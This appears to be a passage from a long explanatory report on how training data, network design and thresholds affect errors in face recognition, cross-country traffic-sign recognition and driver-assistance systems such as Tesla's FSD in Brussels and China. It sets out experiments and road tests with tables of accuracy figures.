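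*Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero et al.) compared women and men using images that were similar in make-up, head pose, facial expression and whether hair covered the forehead. Pairs of images of the same person were still less clearly separated from pairs of different people among women than among men. Cosmetics are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. Hair might still contribute, because it can change a face's appearance without covering the forehead.

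### Network design and the training objective

Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* that biases are inherent in network architectures themselves, meaning how the layers are arranged and connected. They searched through many designs and found several that combined accuracy and fairness better than other accurate networks, often by a large margin. These designs also beat existing methods for reducing bias on two widely used sets of celebrity and web photographs.

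The result shows that a developer can reduce a gap by changing the network's design, without collecting new images. It does not rule out training data as a cause, because a network has no bias between groups until it is trained. A design may be fairer because it learns more from the few images of a rare group, in which case the shortage of images is still part of the cause. Gwilliam and colleagues found that the choice of training faces mattered far more than the choice of method, but their four methods all used the same basic network, so they did not compare designs.

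Developers can also change the training objective, for example by weighting the loss by group. Grother and colleagues found a few search algorithms, including one from Idemia, with no detectable difference in false alarms between groups, and some of these were among the most accurate in the test. Idemia had publicly described its approach in 2018, which apparently involved changing the training objective. A search algorithm can therefore avoid a detectable gap in false alarms, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that result came from the objective and how much from the training images.

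### A threshold set on one group

If a vendor sets the threshold using only white men's scores, part of another group's higher error rate could come from that choice rather than from the training images.

Some results suggest that the threshold is much of the problem. Grother and colleagues cite a study of US police portraits in which African Americans had more false matches than white people but fewer false non-matches. Both differences would be expected if African Americans' scores were shifted upwards for genuine and false pairs alike. A separate threshold for each group could remove such a difference, if the system had a reliable and lawful way to choose the threshold.

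A separate threshold for women would not be enough. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* found that scores for two photos of the same woman were closer to scores for photos of two different women than the equivalent scores were for men, even after training on equal numbers of men and women. A threshold that gave women the same false match rate as men would therefore usually wrongly reject more women than men. In either case, the threshold turns a difference in scores into a difference in errors, but it doesn't explain why the scores differ.

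### What is settled for each kind of error

In the face-detection experiment by Moussi and colleagues, training images changed a modern detector's performance by a few points. This supports the modest version of the claim for Black faces and contradicts the strong one. It does not explain the much larger failures at the kiosk, which used an older type of detector.

Training data is probably a major cause of the differences in false matches between races, because the contrast between East Asian and Western developers' algorithms is hard to explain through cameras or the faces themselves. But the direct experiments have not measured how a group's false match rate at a fixed threshold changes as its share of the training set grows, which is the effect that matters most at a door. Gwilliam and colleagues combined both kinds of error into one accuracy figure, and Albiero and colleagues held the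 false match rate constant. A small share of the training data is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap for women, because training on equal numbers of women and men still left women's scores less well separated than men's.

In most of the evidence on race, the photo itself affects false non-matches more than the training mix does. In the two portrait tests, training on equal numbers of men and women removed between none and about a third of women's disadvantage. The exception is when a group is missing from the training data altogether. When the share of men in the training set was cut from a quarter to zero and women replaced them, the share of men wrongly rejected rose from 1.4% to 9.1%.

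## Road signs: what happens when a recogniser trained in one country is tested in another

Road signs allow a more direct test of missing training data than faces do, because a researcher can leave every image from one country out of training and then measure the errors on that country's signs. In such tests, the loss in accuracy ranges from a few percentage points to failure on nearly every sign of one type, depending on how the foreign signs differ and what else the training set contains.

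### How signs differ between countries

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals sets common rules for sign design, but many countries have not joined it. Even countries that follow a common convention draw some signs differently, as Gan, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking*. Poland's warning signs are yellow, unlike Germany's. Austria's sign banning lorries with trailers shows only part of the lorry, while Germany's shows all of it.

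Signs differ more outside the convention. Warning signs in the United States are yellow diamonds, and speed limits are white rectangles with black text. Many countries write the word for "stop" in their own language and script. Some sign types exist in only one place, such as Austria's motorway sign that warns of drivers going the wrong way.

Most signs have a counterpart abroad. *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a test of whether self-driving software obeys signs, uses 34 signs from the Russian traffic code. The paper also checks whether other countries express each sign's rule with a sign of their own or a combination of signs and road markings. In countries that follow the Vienna Convention, an average of 92% of the 34 had an equivalent. A recogniser used abroad therefore mostly faces covariate shift, meaning familiar rules in an unfamiliar design, and less often faces unseen classes. However,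 the comparison doesn't count foreign signs that have no Russian equivalent.

### How little the standard data sets cover

For years, researchers mostly trained and tested recognisers on signs from a single country. The best-known collection, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), has 43 sign types. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification*, by Ertler, Mislej and colleagues, lists 20 types for a Swedish set, 47 for an American one and 221 for a Chinese one. Only 45 of the Chinese types have more than 100 examples.

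Ertler and colleagues built a worldwide dataset of street-level photographs, with a target share for each continent, such as 20% for Europe and 10% for Africa. They found that many countries have no complete public catalogue of their signs, so annotators matched each sign to one of thousands of template drawings from Wikimedia Commons. The final list of 400 types covers only about 88,000 of the roughly 257,000 signs that annotators boxed in the fully labelled images. The rest include rarer types and signs too small or too damaged to classify.

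Companies can collect more data. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector that combines a camera with lidar, which measures distance by laser. On Qualcomm driving data from more than 60 countries, it missed 0.49% of signs. This is a good result for those countries, but it does not show how well the detector would work in a country missing from the data. A literature review, *Impact of Traffic Sign Diversity on Autonomous Vehicles*, concludes that a standardised global database of signs would be costly and complex, though possible in the coming decades.

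### American speed-limit signs

In 2013 one of the leading entries in a German sign-detection contest found every prohibitory sign in the test images, and its developers suggested that the problem was largely solved. Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi tried the same method on American roads in *Traffic Sign Detection for U.S. Roads* (2014). The method is related to the Haar cascade used for faces, but it also uses colour and the direction of edges. Their version found 93% of the German prohibitory signs.

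The recogniser found 93.6% of stop signs and 89.2% of warning signs on American roads, with about one false alarm per 11 images for each type. It found 47.7% of speed-limit signs, with 1.64 false alarms per image.

Møgelmose and colleagues had retrained the detector on 3,156 American signs, so this was not a case of missing training data. The detector failed on speed limit signs because they are white rectangles with black text, without a striking colour or unusual shape, and the features it relied on were poor at separating them from everything else on the street. Many of the signs it missed were clearly legible. The researchers included a margin around each sign in the training images to make its edges stand out, but this did not help.

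European signs may still have contributed indirectly to the failure. Researchers had judged the method successful on signs with bright colours and distinctive shapes, and a contest on such signs could not expose its weakness. Modern networks learn their own features, so the 47.7% is weak evidence of how well current detectors work.

### Changing only the pictogram

When a recogniser does worse abroad, the signs could be the cause, but so could the weather, the cameras or the roads. In *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021) removed the other differences by making their own images.

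The researchers started with 14 photographs of signs on Austrian motorways and mirrored each one to get 28. They used software to replace the pictogram in each photograph, so that the same round or triangular sign could show any of 24 prohibitions and warnings. Each pictogram came in three designs: the current Austrian one, the German one, and a new Austrian one that a designer had proposed to improve readability. The researchers then degraded the images with effects such as blur, noise and rain, and lowered the resolution to imitate distance. Corresponding images in the three sets differed only in the pictogram, with any raindrops in the same places.

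They repeated the process three times, which gave 756,000 images, and trained 108 networks of two kinds. The better kind had previously scored 99.66% on GTSRB. When trained on images of all degradation levels, it named the following percentages of signs correctly:

| Trained on | Current Austrian signs | German signs | Proposed Austrian signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Austrian | 98.9 | 83.9 | 80.2 |
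| German | 82.0 | 98.9 | 77.4 |
| Proposed Austrian | not tested | 75.3 | 98.7 |
| Current Austrian and German | 98.7 | 98.7 | 85.5 |
| All three | 98.5 | 98.5 | 98.3 |

Networks recognised each design equally well when they had trained on it. Accuracy fell by 15 to 23 points when they were tested on a different design, and recovered almost completely once the training images included all the designs. Nothing else differed, so the missing training images caused this loss.

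The errors were unevenly spread across sign types, which the averages don't show. When networks trained on German signs were tested on current Austrian ones, the four worst sign types accounted for nearly two-thirds of the drop in performance. The networks recognised the Austrian ban on lorries with trailers only 1.1% of the time, and often mistook it for a ban on all lorries. They still recognised most other types correctly, so a test drive that passed only those signs would not have revealed the problem.

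Maletzky and colleagues then estimated which parts of each image the networks relied on. For the wrong-way-driver sign, the networks used the two cars at the bottom and practically ignored the car and the arrow above them. Those two cars were enough to distinguish this sign from the other 23. Networks trained on the German lorry pictogram seemed to rely on the whole lorry, which the Austrian version doesn't show in full. These look like shortcut features, although the researchers caution that such estimates cannot prove why a network failed.

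The errors would be hard to predict by eye. The proposed Austrian pictograms look more like the German ones than the current Austrian pictograms do, but the networks transferred better between the German and the current Austrian designs. The researchers have no explanation for this.

The experiment is artificial in some ways. Four of the 24 signs do not exist in Germany, so the researchers assembled or borrowed pictograms for them. Manufacturers usually train on signs from several countries, and a network that must distinguish hundreds of types may rely on more of each pictogram than one with only 24 to distinguish. In the table, though, even training on both current designs gave only 85.5% accuracy on the proposed one.

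### A German detector in Poland, Sweden and France

Wu and colleagues tested only detection, which means separating signs from the background without identifying their type. They used the Zenseact Open Dataset, a collection of driving images from several European countries. They trained a detector on the German images and tested it on held-out images from each country.

The measure is average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many of the signs the detector finds with how many of its detections are right. A detection counts as right if its box overlaps the annotator's box enough. The German detector scored 0.552 in Germany, 0.494 in both Poland and Sweden, and 0.447 in France.

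Comparing the German detector's score in Poland with its score at home, a drop of 0.058, understates the loss. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the detector, continuing its training on all the Polish training images, its score on Polish roads rose to 0.640. Polish signs were apparently easier to detect than German ones, at least in this data set. The unadapted detector scored 0.146 below the fine-tuned one, a gap two and a half times as large as the drop from the home score. A manufacturer who accepts a small drop from the home score could therefore overlook most of the shortfall.

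Some of the gain may have come from having more images, since the fine-tuned detector had trained on the German set plus more than 20,000 Polish images. Separating the effect of more images from the effect of Polish images would require adding the same number of new German images instead, and Wu and colleagues did not report such a test. The best achievable scores in Sweden and France are also unknown, because the team fine-tuned on only a quarter of the data there.

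The German detector's drop in performance in all three countries is still informative, because a detector that only has to separate signs from background could in principle ignore pictograms and text. Maletzky and colleagues expected pictograms to have little influence on detection, so they left it out of their experiment. But colours, roads and surroundings changed along with the pictograms, and any of these could have contributed to the drop.

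### Choosing which places to photograph

Sending test cars across a whole country is expensive, and most of what they record resembles the roads at home. Wu and colleagues looked for a way to use public street-view photographs to identify the useful places in advance.

For each location they retrieved up to ten photographs taken within 10 metres of it. A vision-language model, GPT-5 mini, listed every sign it could see and described each one by eight attributes: its category, its shape, the colours of its border, background and symbol, the symbol itself, any text, and the language. They also had a list of attributes for the signs in the German driving images. A sign's score is the number of attributes in which it differs from the most similar German sign, and a place's score is the sum over its signs:

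score of a place = Σ (smallest number of attributes in which a sign differs from any German sign)

In an invented example, a Polish junction has a yellow triangle that warns of a bend and a white panel with an instruction in Polish. The triangle differs from a German one only in background colour, so it scores 1. If the closest German panel differs only in text and language, the Polish panel scores 2, and the junction scores 3. A stretch of road with an ordinary "50" sign scores 0.

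The researchers then fine-tuned the detector on driving images from the highest-scoring places. For comparison, they chose places at random, and also by how far their street-view photographs were from the nearest German images in the feature space of a general-purpose network. With a quarter of each country's training images, the average precision was:

| How the images were chosen | Poland | Sweden | France |
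|---|---|---|---|
| No local images | 0.494 | 0.494 | 0.447 |
| At random | 0.596 | 0.531 | 0.463 |
| By distance from German images | 0.598 | 0.566 | 0.513 |
| By sign attributes | 0.639 | 0.585 | 0.539 |

In Poland, using a quarter of the images, chosen by attributes, worked as well as using all of them. In France, a random quarter barely helped, while the attribute method recovered 0.092. The data set has about a third as many images with signs from France as from Poland, so a random quarter may have contained few unfamiliar signs.

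The distance method did worse because its features describe the whole scene. One of the places it ranked highly had a street-view photograph that didn't show a traffic scene.

The scores vary by chance, so small differences mean little. With random selection, for instance, three-quarters of the Polish images gave a lower score (0.615) than half of them did (0.638). The attribute method's advantage is larger than this difference and appears in all three countries.

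It is less certain that the method works for the intended reason. A place's score is a sum, so a junction with many signs tends to score higher than a road with few, and the detector may have benefited partly from seeing more signs per image. A comparison with places chosen only by their number of signs would show whether it did. The text attribute also adds points for any unfamiliar place name, even on a sign that otherwise looks German.

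The researchers also chose among images that test cars had already taken, rather than driving to collect new ones. In some cases, the sign in the street-view photograph was hidden from the car or had since disappeared. They estimate that describing one photograph every 20 metres along all of Poland's roads would cost about $8,600 in model fees, not counting storage and retrieval. Driving those roads would probably cost far more.

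### From two countries to a million images

*TSCLIP* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to test whether training a system to name signs from many countries can make up for leaving one country out. It combined ten existing data sets and kept the 46 sign types that were common across them. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, averaged 51.9% on the other eight sets when trained on Chinese and Slovenian signs, and only 21.2% on American signs.

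They compared it with CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on hundreds of millions of web images with captions. CLIP turns pictures and text into feature vectors, and its training brings the vectors of matching pairs close together. To classify a sign, it compares the picture with the name of every sign type and picks the closest match. The TSCLIP method fine-tunes CLIP on signs but mixes some of the original parameters back in after every pass through the data, so the network keeps more of its general knowledge. TSCLIP averaged 77.0% on the eight sets and 53.7% on American signs.

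The group's later data set, TS-1M, is far larger, with about 1.27 million images of 454 sign types (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*). Around 293,000 of these images are altered copies, for example with different brightness or added blur. To combine sources with different labels, the researchers merged sign types that mean the same thing, even if they look different. They kept types separate if they differed in number, direction, vehicle or function, so a limit of 30 and a limit of 40 are separate types.

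They then ran a separate test for each of ten data sets. To test on Polish signs, for example, they removed the Polish data set from training, along with any images from the same region in the other sources. They fine-tuned every network on what was left and measured how many Polish signs it named correctly. The Mapillary set is worldwide, so for that test they removed only the set itself. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for five of the 19 networks. The average covers all ten tests, weighted by their number of images.

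| Network | Germany | Poland | Turkey | United States | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (images only) | 94.9 | 84.6 | 90.2 | 90.7 | 89.0 |
| ConvNeXt (images only) | 94.4 | 86.2 | 93.0 | 95.2 | 91.4 |
| CLIP (images and text) | 94.3 | 97.2 | 97.7 | 95.5 | 93.5 |
| BLIP (images and text) | 94.0 | 86.2 | 90.3 | 91.5 | 90.0 |
| LLaVA (images and text) | 90.1 | 95.7 | 97.3 | 91.7 | 90.4 |

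ResNet50's accuracy on American signs was 21.2% after training on signs from two countries and 90.7% after training on signs from many. Neither training set included American signs. The two experiments also used different lists of sign types and different training settings, so broader data does not explain all of the gap of almost 70 points, but it probably explains most of it.

A broad collection probably helps because it contains something close to most foreign designs. Sweden's warning signs are yellow like Poland's, so a network can learn that yellow triangles are warnings without any images from Poland. The collection also includes many versions of the same sign type, which makes it harder for the network to rely on a detail that only one country's pictogram has.

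These scores are for signs that somebody had already located and cropped, so they leave out the detection errors that Wu and colleagues measured.

### What training on language adds

CLIP was the most accurate network in nine of the ten tests. Its largest advantage over ResNet50 was 12.6 points, on Polish signs, but it was slightly worse on German signs. It also did well on rare types, scoring 92.9% to ResNet50's 83.8% on those with fewer than 40 images in the ordinary TS-1M test set.

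The results do not show that language alone gives CLIP its advantage, because the networks also differ in design, pretraining data and method of adaptation, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Language may help because CLIP links a sign's picture to its meaning, which stays the same across borders. But BLIP also learned from images with text, and it scored only 86.2% on Polish signs, no better than ConvNeXt.

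LLaVA, whose image-processing part comes from a version of CLIP, did nearly as well as CLIP on Polish and Turkish signs, where most of the other networks lagged. This may be because both draw on CLIP's enormous collection of web images, which may well include photographs of Polish and Turkish roads. The researchers removed the target region from the sign data used for fine-tuning, but they could not remove it from the pretraining of a public network. Poland may therefore have been under-represented in CLIP's training data rather than absent from it.

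However, pretraining on web images and captions was not enough by itself. Without fine-tuning, CLIP correctly identified only 6.6% of the signs in the full TS-1M test set when given just the names of the sign types. Adding descriptions of the typical scene and the traffic rule raised this to 9.7%, which is far better than guessing among 454 types but much too low for use in a car. Fine-tuning on the names raised accuracy to about 95%, but it fell to 67% when the researchers added the descriptions only at test time. A change in wording can therefore reduce a network's accuracy, as a change in the pictures does.

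Larger models need less sign-specific training. Gan and colleagues gave a general multimodal model official drawings of the signs in place of training photographs. The model first described the road scene and narrowed down the possible sign types. It then chose among them using descriptions of each drawing's shape, colours and composition, along with notes on how similar signs differ. Accuracy was 93% on the German benchmark and 97% on a Chinese one. On street images from Japan, it was 89% in Sapporo and 85% in Yokohama. The model's own training data may have included photographs from the public benchmarks, so the Japanese figures are probably a better guide to accuracy in an unfamiliar country.

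Large models are slow, which is a drawback in a car that may pass several signs at once and has little time to process them. On one powerful graphics card, Zhao and colleagues' version of CLIP processed 294 signs per second, while LLaVA, which has about seven billion parameters, processed eight.

### Signs that exist in only one country

To test a recogniser abroad, researchers need a list of sign types that applies in both countries. If the training data labels a sign "no overtaking" and the foreign data set uses a code number for it, someone has to match the two labels. A foreign sign with no match in the training data is an unseen class, so researchers often leave it out of the test.

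The TSCLIP experiment used 46 shared sign types. The American data set has 175 types, of which 27 were on the shared list, so the poor score of 21.2% covers only signs that America has in common with other countries. How the recogniser would have handled the other 148 types is unknown.

TS-1M has 454 sign types, so it leaves out far less, but including a type in the list does not guarantee training images of it. If a type exists only in Poland, removing Polish images from training removes every example of it. An ordinary classifier such as ResNet50 may have an output for that type but cannot learn when to use it. CLIP could still recognise the sign if the type's name describes the picture well enough.

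This might explain part of CLIP's advantage in Poland. All 15 image-only networks scored between 84.6% and 88.1% there, despite large differences in design, so they may have failed on largely the same signs. Results for each Polish sign type would show whether the remaining training data lacked those signs. The best image-only network got about 88% of the Polish test images right, so at most about 12% can show signs missing from that data.

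On a real road, the share of signs outside a recogniser's list could be larger. In the worldwide Mapillary images, about two-thirds of the signs that annotators boxed matched none of the 400 listed types. Many of these were unreadable or irrelevant to driving, but a driver who crosses a border will also meet unlisted signs that matter for driving.

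## Driver assistance on unfamiliar roads

When a production car makes a mistake on the road, an outside tester usually has to infer from the display and the car's movements whether it failed to detect an object, misidentified it, or applied the wrong rule. Training on more local photographs can improve detection and identification, but it often does little to correct a wrong rule.

### Seventeen cars and seven signs

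Cars differ widely in how well they read even ordinary signs in good conditions. *Analysis of Market-Ready Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Cars* (Babić, Babić and colleagues, 2021) compared 17 cars from 14 makes on a quiet campus road in Zagreb. Twelve of the cars dated from 2020 and the others from 2014 to 2019. The researchers put up seven new signs, all to the Croatian standard. Each car drove past them once in sunny weather, at 40 to 60 km/h, while a researcher noted what the display showed.

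| | Correct | Nothing shown | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four speed limits (68 readings) | 58 | 4 | 6 |
| Three overtaking bans (51 readings) | 29 | 22 | 0 |

Six cars got all seven signs right, and the worst got two. Seven cars showed none of the overtaking bans, and they account for 21 of the 22 misses in the second row. Babić and colleagues explain that some makes display only speed limits, so most of these misses probably reflect a manufacturer's choice rather than a failure to recognise the sign. The six wrong readings are naming errors, which came from four cars and all involved the limits of 90 and 100. In one case the display showed 30 instead of 90.

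The cars came from the makers' Croatian distributors, so the test did not take them abroad, but in one variation the signs looked different, as they might across a border. The researchers covered the red ring on each sign with black paper and drove the cars past again. Six cars read all seven signs correctly, while four recognised none. One of those four had earlier read every ordinary sign correctly, so the ordinary test had not revealed that it depended on the colour of the ring.

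Each car made only one pass per variation, and the manufacturers did not disclose how their systems work. The dependence on colour could come from the training images or from a hand-written colour filter. A result for one make is weak evidence about another, and most of the recent road tests described below concern Tesla.

### Electronic signs and school zones

Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, published a report in 2018 on trials of five cars with sign recognition. According to Babić and colleagues' summary, the report named several things that could make signs easier for cars to read, including changes to electronic signs, vehicle-mounted signs, and the position and design of signs.

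Electronic signs can cause problems when the camera records them, before the software tries to identify them. Many form their digits from small lamps that flicker too fast for people to notice, and a camera with a short exposure may record a digit with parts missing. Training on such pictures might help, but so might a different camera setting or a sign that flickers less. Tesla's *Intelligent Speed Assist*, a page of the owner's manual, lists digital and temporary signs among the causes of wrong speed-limit information.

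In school zones, the lower speed limit applies only at certain times. Zheng (2026), in *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days*, describes daily drives in Queensland in a Tesla with Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver supervises. The researchers had to intervene more than 90% of the time at time-restricted limits such as school zones. In one case, the car obeyed a school-zone limit in the evening, long after school hours.

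In that case the car had the right number, from the sign or from a map, but applied it at the wrong time. The cause of the other failures is less clear. A car that speeds through a school zone may have missed the sign, failed to read the hours on it, or had no information that it was a school day. Tesla seems to leave part of this task to the driver. According to its manual, when the map contains a conditional limit, the screen shows it below the ordinary limit, and the driver has to work out which one applies.

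Zheng does not give the number of school zones in the test, so the 90% is hard to compare with other results. The team recorded more than 500 events in which the driver had to take over or the system showed an important weakness, most of them in everyday situations. The car misclassified e-scooter riders as pedestrians. It also wove from side to side almost every time it approached one small bridge, apparently because it misinterpreted the road markings or layout.

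Zheng suggests that road agencies repeat speed-limit signs more often. If a car misses one sign in ten, and the misses are independent, it will miss two in a row only 1% of the time. But extra signs won't help a car that reads the limit correctly and ignores the hours when it applies.

### Tesla in Brussels

In July 2026 johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, tested FSD over three days and about 400 km. Its summary, *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), reports that the car exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h segments tested in the Brussels region. In those segments it averaged 44 km/h. The group cites a World Health Organization estimate that a pedestrian is almost six times as likely to die when hit at 44 km/h as at 30.

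The display was wrong even more often than the speed, showing the driver an incorrect limit in the great majority of the 30 km/h zones. In many of them, the car correctly recognised the 30 sign but then displayed a limit of 50.

A sign recogniser that lacked suitable training images would probably have missed the sign or misread its number. Here the error arose only later, when the software worked out which limit applied to the road.

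A car can display 50 even when its camera has correctly read a 30 sign. The map may contain an old limit that overrides the camera. Tesla's manual lists incorrect or outdated map data as a cause of wrong limits, and the general limit in Brussels was 50 until 2021. The software may also treat a zone sign like an ordinary speed-limit sign and drop the 30 at the next junction, although a zone continues until another sign ends it. Or it may wrongly apply the sign only to a side street.

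Engineers could tell some of these faults apart by driving the same streets repeatedly. If the map is outdated, the display should show 50 on the same streets each time until someone corrects the map. If the software drops zone limits too early, the display should show 30 just after the sign and switch to 50 after a junction, whatever the street. Neither fault is caused by missing photographs of signs, so the Brussels test is weak evidence for the training-data explanation.

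Training data could still have affected the car's speed. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence supporting the company's application in Europe, describes the core of FSD as a neural network that learns to imitate good human driving. Tesla has recorded about 2 million miles of manual driving in Europe for this purpose. If those drivers often exceeded 30 km/h in 30 zones, the network could have learned to do the same, whatever the display showed. But 44 km/h is also a natural speed for a car whose software has set the limit at 50.

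A car sometimes deliberately exceeds a speed limit it has recognised. Tesla asked European regulators for an exemption that would let the car exceed the detected limit when this suits the surrounding traffic. The Swedish Transport Administration recommended that the regulators reject FSD unless Tesla removes a function that lets drivers set speeds above the posted limit, according to GoAuto's *Sweden opposes Tesla FSD technology* (2026). The car's display is therefore a better guide than its speed to which signs it recognised.

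The car's behaviour on cycle streets is more likely to result from missing local examples. Belgian law forbids drivers to overtake cyclists on these streets, but the car repeatedly tried to. The system may have had no label for the cycle-street sign, which would make it an unseen class, or it may have recognised the sign but lacked the rule. On most roads it is right to overtake a slow cyclist when there is room, so a network that learned from ordinary roads would need Belgian examples or an explicit instruction to stay behind. Belgium is not among the eight European countries where Tesla reports the most driving. johanna.be found the car cautious and courteous around cyclists and pedestrians, so it does not seem to have a general problem with cyclists.

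The group sent its report to RDW, the Dutch authority that had approved FSD in April, and to the Flemish ministry that had accepted the system in Belgium. According to Claims Journal, RDW replied that it would consider the report as part of its monitoring, and that it must thoroughly evaluate all the relevant information before drawing any conclusion. Xavier Lesenne, a spokesperson for the Flemish ministry, called FSD "a learning system" that adapts over time and said the driver "remains 100% responsible".

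The problem with the display remains even though the driver is legally responsible, because drivers rely on the display when they supervise the car. A driver who does not know the street and sees a limit of 50 has little reason to brake at 44. If the fault is in the map or the zone rule, Tesla will have to correct it, because more driving on the same streets might not fix it.

### What Tesla's own tests measure

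Tesla did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment on the Belgian test. Earlier in September, it had released a study that found cars using FSD do not speed excessively and match the speed of surrounding traffic, Claims Journal reports. *Article 39* contains an analysis with a similar result, probably from the same study. Tesla took 708 random samples from its European test drives and removed those at low speed. In 98% of the remaining 680, the car drove no faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it. In the other 12, it drove no faster than the fastest of those vehicles.

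This result is compatible with the Belgian one because Tesla compared the car's speed with that of other traffic rather than with the legal limit. If everyone drives at 45 in a 30 zone, a car driving at 44 passes Tesla's comparison.

Tesla's sampling also leaves out the cases that matter most here. A sample qualified only if the car was exceeding the limit that the system itself had determined, so a car driving at 44 in a 30 zone would not qualify if the system had set the limit at 50. The samples also had to include at least one other vehicle ahead or behind, whereas johanna.be measured the highest speeds in free-flowing traffic.

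Tesla also tested FSD on a fixed route in each of six European cities between June and November 2025. The company says it had not trained the system on any of these routes. The results look far better than those from Brussels and Queensland:

| Type of road | Tesla's fixed routes | Independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| School zones | Passed 649 of 652 tests | Driver intervened more than 90% of the time at time-restricted limits (Queensland) |
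| Low-speed residential streets | Passed 196 of 199 tests | Exceeded the 20 km/h limit in 42% of cases (Belgium) |

The tests differ in place, date and probably software version, and Brussels was not one of Tesla's six cities. They also measured different things. The Belgian group compared the car's speed with the legal limit, while Tesla counted a test as passed if the safety driver did not need to intervene. The driver was supposed to prevent traffic violations, but one who tolerated some speeding or trusted a wrong limit on the display would have recorded a pass.

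Tesla ran more than 230,000 tests with no safety-critical events, which is better evidence that the car can handle European junctions and crossings under supervision. johanna.be's remarks about how the car responded to pedestrians and cyclists are consistent with this. Regulators would need measurements that compare the car's performance with the actual legal speed limits to assess claims about those limits.

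EU member states had planned to vote on Tesla's FSD driver-assistance software on 6 October 2026, but the vote did not take place. Loupia reported that the committee would instead spend 25 minutes on further discussion (*Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne*, 2026). The next possible date for a vote is 15 December (European Transport Safety Council, *Q&A*, 2026). Germany's transport minister supports a quick approval (Stan, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*, 2026), and a French official has said that France will also vote in favour (AsiaOne, *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough*, 2026).

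### Tesla in China

In January 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that the company was short of training data from China because the Chinese government would not let it move training video out of the country and the US government would not let it train the system there. Tesla was therefore using videos of Chinese streets available on the internet, according to Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk’s dream of Tesla robotaxis has been stymied in China*.

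Ordinary videos of Chinese streets can show a network what the signs, lanes and vehicles there look like, but they are less useful for teaching it to drive. Tesla's FSD uses eight cameras and learns from the actions of human drivers, whereas these videos usually have one viewpoint and no record of how the driver steered or braked.

Tesla released a limited version of FSD for Chinese city streets on 25 February 2025. The car blogger Chen Zhen soon shared footage of a drive that resulted in seven fines, according to Automotive World. The car drove in cycle lanes, crossed solid lines and went straight from turning lanes.

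The state-owned news outlet Shine compared the Tesla with two Chinese cars:

| Car | Traffic violations | Driver interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD | 34 | 24 |
| Li Auto L7 | 14 | 9 |
| Aito M9 | 14 | 12 |

The difference fits the training-data explanation, since Chinese companies can more easily collect video on Chinese roads. But one session cannot give reliable error rates, and the cars differ in more than their training data. The two Chinese cars also broke the rules 14 times each, so access to local roads did not prevent such errors.

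Reports from other drivers suggest that several steps failed. Electrek's *Tesla drivers are racking up fines using FSD in China* mentions that the system mistook red balloons for traffic lights. This naming error could result from too few training images of red balloons over a street, although the resemblance might also mislead a system with plenty of local data. The navigation display also sometimes placed the car in the wrong lane, an error about the car's own position.

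For many of the fines, it is hard to tell which step failed, because the police camera records the same violation whatever the cause. A car that goes straight ahead from a turning lane may have missed the arrow on the road, recognised it but chosen the wrong path, or misjudged which lane it was in. A car that uses a cycle lane when turning may not have recognised the lane, or may have lacked the Chinese rule against doing so.

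Bus lanes are a clearer example of why more video may not be enough. Musk called them one of the biggest challenges in China, because cars may use them only at certain hours and drivers who enter at other times get an automatic ticket. Tesla evidently knew about the rule before the release. To follow it, the car has to find the sign, read the hours, compare them with the current time, and leave the lane in time.

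Suppose a bus lane closes to cars at 7 am. The street looks almost the same at 6:59 and at 7:01, but the right answer changes from "allowed" to "forbidden". For a system that uses only the picture and cannot read the sign, this is a form of concept shift, and no number of street videos can resolve it. It needs the time as an input, together with the hours from the sign or a map. Fan (2025) reports in *Tesla prepares to deploy long-awaited self driving features in China* that Tesla had already made a mapping and navigation deal with the Chinese company Baidu. A map that included the hours would help if it were kept up to date.

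Tesla soon suspended the 2025 release pending regulatory approval, AsiaOne reports. On 4 December 2026 the company began rolling out a new version, called Tesla Assisted Driving, to select models. It covers city streets and intersections, and drivers must still supervise it. *特斯拉V14在华开启推送，FSD这次终于来了？* (林, 2026) reports that several owners said they had received version 14 of FSD. According to the update notice, the system cannot yet drive through motorway toll stations.

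Neither of these reports describes any driving errors or explains what data Tesla used to train the new version. It is too early to expect useful figures on errors, as Tesla says activation will take two to six weeks. If the new version makes fewer errors than the one from 2025, the reason could be more local data or almost two years of general improvements to the software.

### Volvo and the kangaroo

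Volvo developed its large-animal detection in Sweden, where drivers mainly have to watch for moose and deer. In 2017 the company's technical manager in Australia, David Pickett, told the broadcaster ABC that the system had trouble with kangaroos because they appeared further away when they were in the air and closer when they landed.

This effect follows from a common way to estimate distance with a camera. On a flat road, the further away an animal stands, the higher its feet appear in the picture. Software that assumes the feet are on the ground can therefore calculate the distance from their position. If the camera is at height h and the animal's feet are at height z above the road, an animal at true distance D appears to be at

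apparent distance = D · h / (h − z)

In a hypothetical example, a camera is 1.3 m above the road and a kangaroo 20 m away is in mid-hop, with its feet 0.5 m off the ground. A system that assumes the feet are on the road would estimate the distance as 32.5 m, then 20 m when the kangaroo lands. A car that also measures distance by radar could correct the error.

The car may have recognised the kangaroo as a large animal but misjudged where it was. Its developers had not designed the system for this situation, but more photographs of kangaroos would not fix a formula that assumes every animal has its feet on the road. Engineers would have to change the formula, or train a network to estimate distance from examples that include animals in mid-jump.

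### Pedestrians by age and skin tone

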